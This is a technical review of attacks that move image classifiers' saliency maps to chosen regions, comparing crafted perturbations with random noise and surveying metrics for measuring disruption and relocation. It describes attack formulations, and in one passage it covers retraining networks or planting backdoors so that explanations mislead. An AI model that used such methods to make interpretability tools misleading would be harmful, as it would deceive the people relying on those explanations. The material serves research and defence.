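# Moving saliency maps to chosen image regions: crafted perturbations compared with random noise

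## Saliency maps and the ways of disturbing them

A saliency map gives each pixel or patch of an image a score for how much it matters to a model's output. People usually view the map as a heat map laid over the image. In a photograph of a dog, for example, the muzzle and ears might be bright and the lawn dark. Engineers use these maps to debug image classifiers, and a doctor might use one to find the part of a scan that led a model to indicate a possible disease. The scores are also called attributions, and the methods for computing them are called explanation or interpretation methods.

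Small changes to an image can disturb a saliency map without changing the model's answer. Random noise too faint to notice reshuffles the top-scoring pixels but mostly preserves the map's overall shape. An optimised change of the same size can move the bright area to a region chosen in advance.

### From an image to a class score

A colour image reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, three intensities (red, green and blue) for each pixel, normally on a scale from 0 to 255. From these the network computes one score $S_c$ for every class $c$ it knows. Networks trained for the ImageNet challenge, a long-standing benchmark, know 1,000 classes and so output 1,000 scores. A last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

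$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}}$$

The class with the highest score is the prediction.

Many saliency methods use the raw score of the predicted class, before the softmax. The probability of "dog" can rise because the dog score went up or because the cat score went down, and a map of the probability would mix the two. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses raw scores for this reason when generating synthetic images typical of a class, and also uses them for its saliency maps.

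### Two maps built from gradients

The same paper brought the oldest and plainest of these maps, the simple gradient, to deep networks. Its starting point is a model that is just a weighted sum of pixels, $S_c(I) = w^\top I + b$. There the size of each weight tells how important its pixel is. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one image $I_0$ it behaves roughly like one, and the gradient supplies the weights:

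$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A pixel's saliency score measures how strongly the class score would respond to a tiny change in that pixel. Simonyan and colleagues ignore the sign of this response and, for colour images, keep the largest of the three channel values. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses.

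Later work on disturbing the maps adds a normalisation. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, divide every score by the total:

$$I(x)_j = \frac{|\nabla_x S(x)_j|}{\sum_i |\nabla_x S(x)_i|}$$

The scores of an image then always sum to one, so when one region gains attribution, the rest of the image loses the same amount. Doubling every score would count as no change.

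Simple gradients are known to miss some inputs that affect the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. ReLU, the activation function in most image networks of that period, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, reaching 1 at $x = 1$ and then staying flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so the simple gradient gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ was responsible for the entire rise.

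Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any content, usually a black picture. With $F$ for the network's output, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

This amounts to fading the picture in from black, averaging each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplying that average by the pixel's total change. In the toy network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is one half. Since $x$ changes by 2, its score is 1, which equals the rise in $f$. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero, however much the classifier depends on it.

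### Three maps that pass credit backwards

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also compares the image with a reference, but doesn't evaluate the network at points between them. It runs the network on both inputs and records the difference in each neuron's activation. It then distributes the difference in the final output backward through the layers, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs according to how much their own differences contributed. Because the method uses finite differences, an input can receive credit even where the gradient is zero. The contributions sum to the change in output, as with integrated gradients, and computing them takes a single backward pass. The user has to supply the reference, and Shrikumar and colleagues say that a good choice depends on knowing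 the domain. For white handwritten digits on black, they use an all-black image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation is slightly older. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) treat the output score as the total "relevance" and distribute it back through the layers to the pixels. In their basic rule, each input to a neuron receives a share of the neuron's relevance proportional to the input's activation times its connection weight. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Pixel scores are positive for evidence that the class is present and negative for evidence against it. Bach and colleagues define the method as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy, so a result about one rule need not hold for the others.

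Grad-CAM builds its saliency map from the feature maps at the end of a convolutional network's image processing. These are small grids that record where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), who introduced the method, average the gradient of the class score over each feature map, use that average as the map's weight, add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero. For two common networks in their paper, the result is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells. When the grid is stretched over a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A Grad-CAM map therefore looks like a soft blob and a simple gradient map like a cloud of speckles, so "the top-scoring pixels" means something rather different for each.

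All five methods measure properties of the network at one input, or along a line that ends there, and those properties may change when the input changes. The simple gradient is the clearest case because it depends only on the slope of the class score, not its value, and two neighbouring images can have nearly the same score but quite different slopes.

### The perturbation budget

Measuring how much a map changes under a small perturbation requires a definition of "small". The usual convention is to cap the change to each pixel. The perturbation budget, epsilon ($\epsilon$), is the most that any single pixel may change in each of its three colour channels. A perturbation $\delta$ must therefore satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the left side is the largest change anywhere in the image. The cap does not limit how many pixels change, so all 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour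 image may change at once.

With $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0 to 255 scale, a mid-grey value of 128 can change to anything from 120 to 136. The maximum change in either direction is about 3 per cent of the full range, or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A viewer who sees only the altered picture will normally take it for the original. If the two are enlarged and compared side by side, a clear sky may show a faint grain that fur or foliage would hide. Papers use different scales, so their values of $\epsilon$ cannot always be compared directly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses $\epsilon = 0.007$ in a well-known demonstration. That would be almost two steps of an ordinary 8-bit image on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is one step here because the attacked network rescales its inputs differently.

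Such changes may not be invisible. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested people on pictures altered to mislead classifiers, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Participants asked to name the object made few mistakes even at 16. But when they had to choose which of two altered versions of the same picture looked more like a cat, for example, their choice matched the network's slightly more often than chance, on 52 per cent of trials in one experiment at a budget of 2. These perturbations were designed to change labels, not saliency maps, so the result applies only loosely here. Still, it is safer to say that a perturbation at $\epsilon = 8$ does not change what a person takes the picture to show than to call it imperceptible.

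### One problem in four versions

Ghorbani and colleagues wrote down the problem that most later work shares. Given an image $x$ and a network with fixed weights, find the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \mathrm{Prediction}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{Prediction}(x)$$

Here $D$ is some measure of how much the map has changed. The attacker wants to change the map as much as the budget allows while keeping the prediction the same.

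The second condition makes a perturbation prediction-preserving. Its weak form, the formula above, requires only that the top class stay on top. A picture whose dog probability fell from 0.95 to 0.40, with cat close behind at 0.35, would pass. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) uses a strict form, in which the whole vector of class probabilities should stay approximately the same. A perturbation that meets the strict form is harder to detect, since somebody watching the model's confidence would see nothing odd. It also gives cleaner evidence, because a changed map may partly reflect a changed decision if the confidence has collapsed, but not if every output has stayed the same.

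The versions of the problem differ in their choice of $D$, and random-sign noise has none. It moves each pixel up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, with equal probability and without any knowledge of the network. Researchers use it as the baseline. It is a fairly generous one because every pixel changes by the maximum allowed, so no perturbation under the same cap can be larger overall.

The next kind of perturbation is crafted only to disturb the map, in whatever direction works best. Two variants from Ghorbani and colleagues recur throughout the literature. One lowers the scores of the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest, and the other moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position. The attacker does not specify where the attribution should go in either variant.

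A region-targeted perturbation specifies where the saliency should move. The attacker chooses a set of pixels $\mathcal{A}$, such as a patch of cloud above a truck, and maximises the sum of the normalised scores inside it, $\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} I(x+\delta)_i$. Because the scores of the whole image sum to one, this sum is the region's share of all attribution. The objective does not depend on how the scores are distributed within the region or outside it.

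The most demanding version prescribes the score of every pixel. Dombrowski and colleagues start from a complete target map $h^t$, for instance the map of another photograph, and look for an altered image whose map is close to it. To show how freely the target can be chosen, they made one picture's map spell out a sentence announcing the manipulation. They define the problem by limiting the perturbation's overall size rather than the change to each pixel, so their results do not correspond exactly to a given epsilon. A single bright region is a special case of a target map. Several later papers use a plain square as the target, which means they also penalise attribution outside the square.

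Papers use "targeted" inconsistently, which causes misreadings. Ghorbani and colleagues use "targeted perturbations" in their introduction and discussion for all crafted perturbations, as opposed to random noise, but in their algorithm they use "targeted attack" only for the version aimed at a chosen region. Dombrowski and colleagues reserve "targeted" for reproducing a given map and describe the earlier results as untargeted, with an "unstructured change" in the map. That description fits Ghorbani's top-$k$ and centre-of-mass variants but not the region variant. In research on misclassification, "targeted" means forcing one particular wrong label. So a sentence such as "targeted perturbations change saliency maps far more than noise does" may be evidence that an attacker can steer the map, or only that an attacker can disrupt it.

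### Neighbouring attacks that change something else

These perturbations are related to the better-known ordinary adversarial example, an image that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get the label wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues made such images with a single gradient step. The alteration may well change the saliency map too, but it is not designed to, and a different map is unsurprising when the label has changed.

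Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, sort the possibilities by what the attacker does to each of the two outputs:

| Name | Prediction | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only (the ordinary adversarial example) | altered | ignored |
| Explanation-preserving | altered | kept |
| Explanation-only | ignored | altered |
| Prediction-preserving | kept | altered |
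| Dual | altered | altered |

They also specify separately whether an attack targets a particular label and whether it targets a particular map, which removes most of the ambiguity just described. The random noise and crafted perturbations compared here belong with the prediction-preserving row, although noise preserves the prediction only by chance. Dual attacks change the label and map together, so they can pair a wrong answer with a map that appears to support it. An explanation-preserving attack makes a wrong answer harder to notice by keeping the map that an analyst would have expected for the right one.

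The methods described so far alter the picture, but one can alter the network instead. Baniecki and Biecek (2023) cover both kinds of attack in their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*. In their notation, the first kind replaces $x$ with $x'$ and the second replaces the model $f_\theta$ with $f_{\theta'}$, where $\theta$ are the network's weights. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained existing networks to produce misleading maps across the whole ImageNet validation set, for example by always highlighting the picture's border. This lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, Fang and Choromanska (2022) planted a backdoor during training, so that the map stays correct on clean pictures and moves only when a trigger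 such as a particular photo filter is present.

An attacker who alters the image must control the model's input and, in the basic methods, have access to its gradients, and must repeat the work for each image. Altering the model instead requires helping to build or distribute it, but every user's maps are then suspect even if no one touches an image. If a faint perturbation moves the map of an honestly trained classifier, the classifier was already sensitive to it. When a network's weights have been doctored, someone has made its maps misleading on purpose, and those maps need not look unstable.

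## How to measure whether attribution has moved, and where to

The attacker's optimisation problem contains a term $D$ for how much the map has changed, which researchers have defined in many ways. For a photo of a dog on a lawn, some common measures give the same score whether the map's bright pixels have swapped positions within the dog or its bright area has moved from the dog to the lawn.

### An example with eight pixels

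In an example map of eight pixels, the scores sum to one. Region A, the object, has scores of .20, .18, .16 and .16, so it holds 70 per cent of the attribution. Region B, a patch of background, has scores of .10, .08, .07 and .05, so it holds the other 30 per cent.

Suppose noise changes the scores in A to .16, .15, .21 and .18 and leaves B unchanged. The two highest scores move from A's first and second pixels to its third and fourth, but A still holds 70 per cent of the attribution. Now suppose a crafted perturbation instead swaps the scores of A and B, pixel for pixel. The top two pixels are then both in B, and A's share falls to 30 per cent. The overlap with the original top two pixels is zero in both cases, so reporting only that overlap would miss the difference between them.

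Other measures do separate the two cases. The centre-of-mass values in the table are for pixels in a row at positions 1 to 8, with A on the left.

| Measure, compared with the original map | Noise within A | Swap of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap | 0% | 0% |
| Top-4 overlap | 100% | 0% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.80 | −0.55 |
| Pixel pairs still in the same order | 23 of 28 | 10 of 28 |
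| Mean squared error | 0.0007 | 0.010 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.88 | −0.79 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Shift of the centre of mass | 0.13 pixels | 1.60 pixels |
| Region share of A afterwards | 70% | 30% |

### Measures based on rank

Top-k overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that are still among the top $k$ after the perturbation. Ghorbani and colleagues chose it because users often care only about the most important features, and they set $k$ to 1,000 for ImageNet images. That is about 2 per cent of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image, so two unrelated maps would overlap by about 2 per cent by chance.

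The result depends heavily on $k$. In the eight-pixel example, the noise scores zero at $k = 2$ and 100 per cent at $k = 4$. The result also doesn't depend on how far the attribution moves, so a pixel that loses its place to its immediate neighbour counts as lost, just as if the attribution had gone to the far corner. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, propose measures that take the locality of pixels into account, so that a high score moving to an adjacent pixel need not count as a loss.

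Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole map. It replaces every score with its rank and correlates the two lists of ranks. With $n$ pixels, no ties, and $d_i$ for the change in pixel $i$'s rank, it comes to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation of 1 means the two maps rank the pixels in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed. Kendall's rank correlation is a similar measure, which *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes as the proportion of pixel pairs that keep their order.

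Both measures give every pixel equal weight. In a typical map most pixels are nearly dark, and reordering them can lower the correlation sharply without visibly changing the heat map. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) repeats a warning from earlier work that rank measures can penalise changes in attribution unfairly. Rank measures can also miss a large change. If the brightest pixel becomes far brighter than the rest, the order of the pixels stays the same and Spearman's correlation remains at 1.

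### Measures based on the scores themselves

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the two maps, pixel by pixel. It depends on the scale of the maps. In the example, the swap gives an error of 0.010, but multiplying every score by five, so that the brightest pixel is 1, raises the error to 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues normalise their maps to sum to one. With about 50,000 pixels, the average score is then about 0.00002 and the errors are tiny; in their optimisation they weight the map's error by $10^{11}$. Errors from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

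Pearson's correlation removes the problem of scale. It subtracts each map's average score and divides by the spread:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

Making a map uniformly brighter or stretching its contrast leaves $r$ unchanged.

Cosine similarity is the same formula without subtracting the averages. The difference matters for maps with no negative scores, because their cosine can never fall below zero. The swap in the example still gets 0.73, which a reader could take for a fair resemblance, even though the two maps mark different halves of the picture as important. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) added cosine distance to its measures because its range doesn't depend on the number of pixels, which makes results on small and large pictures comparable. That is a good reason to use it, but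 readers would also need to know what value two unrelated maps get.

Structural similarity, or SSIM, comes from research on image quality. It compares small patches taken from the same place in the two maps, and a common form of the score for one patch is

$$\frac{2pq + c}{p^2 + q^2 + c}\cdot\frac{2v + c'}{s^2 + t^2 + c'}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the average scores of the two patches, $s^2$ and $t^2$ their variances, and $v$ the covariance between them. The small constants $c$ and $c'$ keep the fractions stable. The first fraction compares brightness and the second compares pattern. The score for the whole map is the average over all patches.

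SSIM compares patches, so it is sensitive to local texture in a way that pixel-by-pixel error is not. But it compares each patch only with the patch at the same position, and mean squared error, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity also compare only matching positions. If a small bright spot moves to a place where the map was dark, all of these measures reflect the dark gap and the new spot, but most of them give about the same value whether the spot moved 20 pixels or 200.

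### Measures of where the attribution lies

The centre of mass is the average position of the attribution, with each pixel weighted by its score:

$$C(x) = \sum_{i,j} I(x)_{i,j}\,(i, j)$$

The shift is the distance between the centres before and after the perturbation. Ghorbani and colleagues remark that it tracked the perceived change in the maps better than the other two measures they used, rank correlation and top-1,000 overlap. They seem to have judged this by looking at the maps themselves, not by collecting ratings from participants. They add that the attack with the largest average shift also produced the most visible change. Because that attack maximises the shift, its high score on this measure was expected, and the visible change is more informative.

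The average position of the attribution, or its centre, can be misleading. If attribution spreads evenly from a dog in the middle of the picture to all four edges, the centre stays in the same place even though the map has changed greatly. If a map has two bright spots, the centre may fall between them, where there is little attribution.

Region share, the quantity that a region-targeted perturbation maximises, directly measures how much of the attribution lies in the chosen region. For a map without negative scores, it is the sum of the scores inside the region divided by the sum over the whole map.

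Evaluations of unattacked saliency maps use measures close to the share of attribution that falls inside a chosen region. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) draws a bounding box around the object and scores how well the attribution falls inside it. One of its measures, the "energy game", is essentially the share of attribution inside the box. To assess a region-targeted perturbation, one moves the box to where the attacker wanted the attribution to go.

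A region's share of the attribution is meaningful only relative to its earlier share and its area. A cloud, for example, may have been fairly bright before the attack. A square that covers a tenth of the picture gets about a tenth of the attribution from a map of random noise, so a share of 12 per cent is barely above chance. One very bright pixel can also raise the share as much as an even glow across the region, although the two look quite different on a heat map.

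Ghorbani and colleagues give no average results for their region-targeted attack because, they say, it needs a separate target area in each image. They support it with examples, such as a truck image whose saliency map moves to the cloud above the truck. An average still seems possible, since one could choose the region in every image by a fixed rule and average the gain in that region's share of the attribution.

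### Distance from the original and closeness to the target

Most of these formulas can compare any two maps, so the choice of maps determines what is measured. Comparing the perturbed map with the original measures disruption, or how far the map has changed, while comparing it with the attacker's target measures relocation. Only closeness to the target, or a gain in the target region's share of attribution, can show that a region-targeted attack succeeded.

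Much of the literature on defences has concentrated on disruption. The defences that *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) reviews all try to keep the perturbed map near the original, and differ mainly in whether they measure the gap by absolute differences, Pearson's correlation or cosine similarity. That makes sense for a defender, because a map that stays in place cannot have moved to the target, but judging an attack also requires measuring whether the map reached the target.

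Hahnemann and colleagues report the two quantities separately. They call the average distance from the original map "vulnerability" and the average distance to the target map "forgeability". With $h$ for the saliency method, $\tilde x$ for the altered image, $r^t$ for the target and $d$ for a distance, usually mean squared error,

$$\mathrm{Vul} = \mathbb{E}\big[d(h(\tilde x), h(x))\big], \qquad \mathrm{For} = \mathbb{E}\big[d(h(\tilde x), r^t)\big]$$

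The second name is a little confusing, as a low forgeability score means a good forgery.

Their results for undefended networks show that disruption, the distance a map moves from the original, can be a poor way to rank attacks. The networks classified 32 by 32 pixel images from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the maps came from Grad-CAM. A prediction-preserving attack aimed at a square moved the maps an average of 0.163 from the originals and brought them within 0.012 of the square. An attack designed only to make the maps as different as possible from the originals moved them 0.329, about twice as far, so it ranked higher on disruption despite having no target region.

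In the same experiment, maps successfully turned into a square had a Pearson correlation of 0.02 with the originals and an SSIM of −0.05, about what one would expect from random static unrelated to the picture. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if the patch averages are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is between uninformative noise and any map. The paper examines a different test, which compares maps before and after part of a network's weights are randomised, but the proof holds for any two maps. It also extends the criticism to several other distance measures. Near-zero similarity to the original is therefore compatible with both a perfect relocation and a ruined map, and the map has to be compared with the target to distinguish them.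 The square maps had a correlation of 0.95 with the target, which indicates that the attribution had moved there.

A disruption score also depends on which perturbations the researchers tried. Max Sensitivity, a measure still in current use, illustrates this. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a variant of integrated gradients, computes it by adding random noise of at most 0.02 to each input value, ten times over. Each time it scales both maps to unit length and divides the distance between them by the size of the noise:

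$$\mathrm{MaxSens}(x) = \max_{m=1,\dots,10} \frac{\|\hat\Phi(x) - \hat\Phi(x+\delta^{(m)})\|_2}{\|\delta^{(m)}\|_2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\hat\Phi$ is the scaled map and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, not the perturbation budget. The paper states that the "max" is a sampled approximation, not an exact worst-case bound. Ten random draws from a space with many thousands of dimensions are unlikely to include a direction that an optimiser would find. A good score is therefore evidence of stability under noise, but very little evidence of stability under crafted perturbations.

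### Tying the fooling rate to human judgement

A distance of 0.012 from the target is clearly small, but 0.08 or 0.13 is much harder to interpret. Hahnemann and colleagues therefore set a threshold $\tau$ and count an altered image as a success if its map comes within $\tau$ of the target. The fooling rate is the fraction of attacked images that succeed. It was 99.8 per cent for the square and the undefended networks.

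They set the threshold using human judgements. They sampled maps from two networks, one undefended and one trained with a defence called ATEX, which they picked because its maps ended up at widely varying distances from the target. Seven annotators independently labelled each map as close to the target or too distant from it, and the majority label was used. They then tried every threshold from 0.02 to 0.20 in steps of 0.001. For each threshold, they computed the fraction of maps labelled close that it accepted (the true positive rate, TPR) and the fraction of maps labelled too distant that it rejected (the true negative rate, TNR). They kept the threshold with the highest value of $\sqrt{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\mathrm{TNR}}$, which favours thresholds that do well on both rates.

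| Target | Agreement among annotators (Fleiss's kappa) | Threshold (mean squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.73 | 0.084 |
| Right half of the picture | 0.70 | 0.141 |
| Left half of the picture | 0.45 | 0.132 |

Fleiss's kappa is 1 when all annotators agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Hahnemann and colleagues describe all three values as high, but the last, 0.45, would usually be called moderate. The left and right halves are mirror images, so the target itself probably doesn't make one harder to judge than the other. The difference may come from the particular maps the annotators saw. Whatever the reason, the left-half threshold is less reliable.

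The thresholds also show that the same error can look different for different targets, since a map at a distance of 0.10 fails for the square but passes for either half. A map can also pass without closely matching its target. Among the sample maps that the paper compares with the square, the one at a distance of 0.08, just inside the threshold, has a Pearson correlation of only 0.55 and an SSIM of 0.43. The measures also rank these samples differently. A map at a distance of 0.04 has an SSIM of 0.81, while one that is closer by mean squared error, at 0.03, has an SSIM of 0.69. Hahnemann and colleagues recommend looking at several measures together.

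This improves on reporting bare distances, as many papers still do, but the thresholds were set for Grad-CAM maps of tiny pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another saliency method or normalisation needs its own calibration. In the eight-pixel example, where the scores sum to one, the original and swapped maps are only 0.010 apart, so under the square's threshold of 0.084 the original would count as a successful copy of the swapped one. The thresholds also depend on who judged the maps. The paper's acknowledgements list four colleagues who helped with the thresholds, so some of the annotators were probably fellow researchers. They also knew which target to look for, and nobody asked them the separate question of whether the same map would mislead a doctor reading a scan.

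### Checking the image and the output

A large change in the map means little if the picture or the model's answer has also changed. Dombrowski and colleagues check both. They use SSIM, Pearson's correlation and mean squared error to compare the manipulated map with its target and the altered picture with the original, and the attack has to score well in both comparisons. The predicted class stayed the same for every image they attacked, and the median change in the network's output vector was of the order of 0.001. The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues includes the label check in its algorithm, which returns the image whose map changed most among the altered images that keep the original label.

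Random noise needs the same check because it preserves the label only by chance. In one example from Kiourti and colleagues, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies when uniform noise of up to 0.05 was added to each input value, and 85 per cent when the noise was up to 0.06. Averaging map changes over all such copies would mix images the network still recognises with images it doesn't.

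Their own proposal is that two inputs should count as similar only if the raw score of the predicted class, $F_y$, is also nearly the same:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta, \qquad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

(Here $\delta$ is a tolerance, not the perturbation.) In principle, this condition is stricter than requiring the same label. In their experiments they set $\delta$ to 5 to cover a broad set of similar images. If all the other scores stay fixed, a drop of 5 cuts the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 148, so the condition allows a large loss of confidence. It also constrains only one score, so another class's score can rise to match it without violating the condition. Comparing the full vector of class probabilities, as the strict form of the prediction-preserving condition requires, detects both problems.

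## What random noise changes and what it leaves in place

Ghorbani and colleagues used random noise as a baseline for their crafted perturbations and found that the noise reshuffled a saliency map's top pixels but mostly preserved its overall shape.

### The random-sign baseline

The experiment used 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, labelled correctly. The researchers computed saliency maps with the simple gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients before and after adding random-sign noise to the images. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients used a flat picture in the dataset's average colour as the reference image.

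At $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0 to 255 scale, the average top-1,000 overlap was below 30 per cent for all three methods, so on average more than 700 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were replaced by others. Two unrelated maps would share about 20 of their top 1,000 pixels, so the noisy map still has a good deal in common with the original. But a claim about any one bright pixel would probably not hold after noise was added.

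According to the paper's appendix, the noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, although small pockets of saliency were sensitive to it. The evidence for this is weaker, because it consists of the maps themselves and the shift in their centre of mass, which can be small even when a map changes a lot. The share of saliency in each region before and after the noise would have been better evidence, but the paper doesn't report it.

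An invented example shows that the two findings are compatible. A dog covers 10,000 pixels of a 50,000-pixel picture and contains all of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. If noise shuffles the dog's scores at random among the dog's pixels, and the lawn's scores among the lawn's pixels, each of the original top pixels has a one in ten chance of being in the new top 1,000. The expected overlap is therefore 10 per cent, although the dog's region share hasn't changed.

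Simple gradient maps are prone to this kind of reshuffling because they look like speckles. Neighbouring pixels on the same ear can have very different scores, and many lie close to the cut-off for the top 1,000, so small changes push some above it and others below. Across a region, the gains and losses largely cancel. If each of the 400 pixels in a 20 by 20 patch started with the same score and changed independently by about half of it, the patch's total would typically change by only 2.5 per cent. (Changes at neighbouring pixels are probably not independent, so the real figure would be higher.)

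The effect of noise is thus modest for regions but not for single pixels. A saliency map is more reliable for showing a radiologist which part of a lung mattered to a model than for comparing two adjacent pixels. Crafted perturbations changed the maps more than noise did, and Ghorbani and colleagues report significant changes at $\epsilon = 2$, a quarter of the budget used for noise.

The paper's average rank correlation of 0.8 under random noise, at an epsilon of about 10, is for influence functions, not saliency maps. Influence functions explain a prediction by ranking the training images according to their effect on it. The test used 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers and a different network, Inception v3.

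### Smaller pictures and the stability of integrated gradients

Ghorbani and colleagues repeated the saliency experiment on CIFAR-10 with their own convolutional network, which reached 73 per cent accuracy, and set $k$ to 100. The crafted perturbations again reduced the top-$k$ overlap and the rank correlation more than noise did. The maps of these small images changed less under the crafted perturbations than the ImageNet maps had, which the researchers attribute to the smaller number of input values.

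That may well be right, but the networks also differ, and so does the meaning of the overlap. For CIFAR-10, the top 100 of 1,024 pixels make up nearly 10 per cent of the picture, compared with about 2 per cent for ImageNet, so two unrelated CIFAR-10 maps would overlap by about 10 per cent by chance.

Integrated gradients was the most stable of the three methods on ImageNet, under both noise and crafted perturbations, and it was also the most stable on CIFAR-10. The way it is computed may explain this. It averages the gradients at 100 points between the reference and the picture, and at a point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the picture, only $\alpha$ times the perturbation is present. The averaging should also smooth out some of the differences between one gradient and the next.

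### Stability scores

Other researchers have turned the idea of comparing an image's map with the maps of its neighbours into general scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate. With $h$ for the saliency method, it is the largest change in the map relative to the change in the image:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\|h(x)-h(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

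In their experiments, "near" meant that no input value differed by more than 0.1. They looked for the maximum with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next point to try and needs no gradients. They limited each search to 200 maps, or 40 for the slowest methods. For categorical data, where a tiny change has no meaning, they proposed a variant that compares a data point only with its neighbours in the test set.

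On photographs 224 pixels wide, the search took so much computation that they ran it on only a few images. One was a picture of a bull mastiff, and the altered version looked almost the same as the original. The network gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for one picture and 0.7307 for the other, yet the simple gradient maps were very different. This is a crafted perturbation, because an optimiser found it in order to change the map. They also added Gaussian noise to a handwritten digit. The probability of the predicted class barely moved, but the maps varied considerably. The maps that varied most came from methods that hide or alter parts of the picture and record the effect on the output.

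*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) introduced max-sensitivity, the score that *FRInGe* estimates from ten random draws. The original score is the largest change in the saliency map across all inputs within a set distance of the starting image, without dividing by the size of the perturbation.

In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump between two images that are arbitrarily close together, so the Lipschitz ratio is unbounded. Max-sensitivity stays finite if the scores are bounded. The table gives some of their results; lower values mean more stable maps.

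| Method | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Square removal | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.33 |

Integrated gradients is again steadier than the gradient on all three datasets, though only slightly on CIFAR-10. However, Kiourti and colleagues ranked saliency methods by a related score, which compares an image with nearby images of the same predicted class, and found that integrated gradients came last for a CIFAR-10 network with 83.9 per cent accuracy and fourth for a poorly trained one with 56.9 per cent. Differences in scale may partly explain the disagreement, because their score, as defined, measures distances between raw attributions, while Ghorbani and colleagues normalise every map to sum to one. The ranking depends on the network and the score as well as the saliency method,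 so these results do not establish integrated gradients as the most stable method in general.

### What a good score is evidence of

Both scores are maxima over all neighbours, crafted perturbations included, and a rough calculation shows how far random draws fall short of them.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose the most damaging perturbation moves each value up or down by epsilon. Random-sign noise matches about half of these directions, and to a first approximation the wrong half cancels the effect of the right half. Drawing more samples barely helps, since the best of ten random draws would typically match 50.2 per cent of the directions and the best of a million about 50.6 per cent. An optimiser with access to the gradients can use them to choose the directions.

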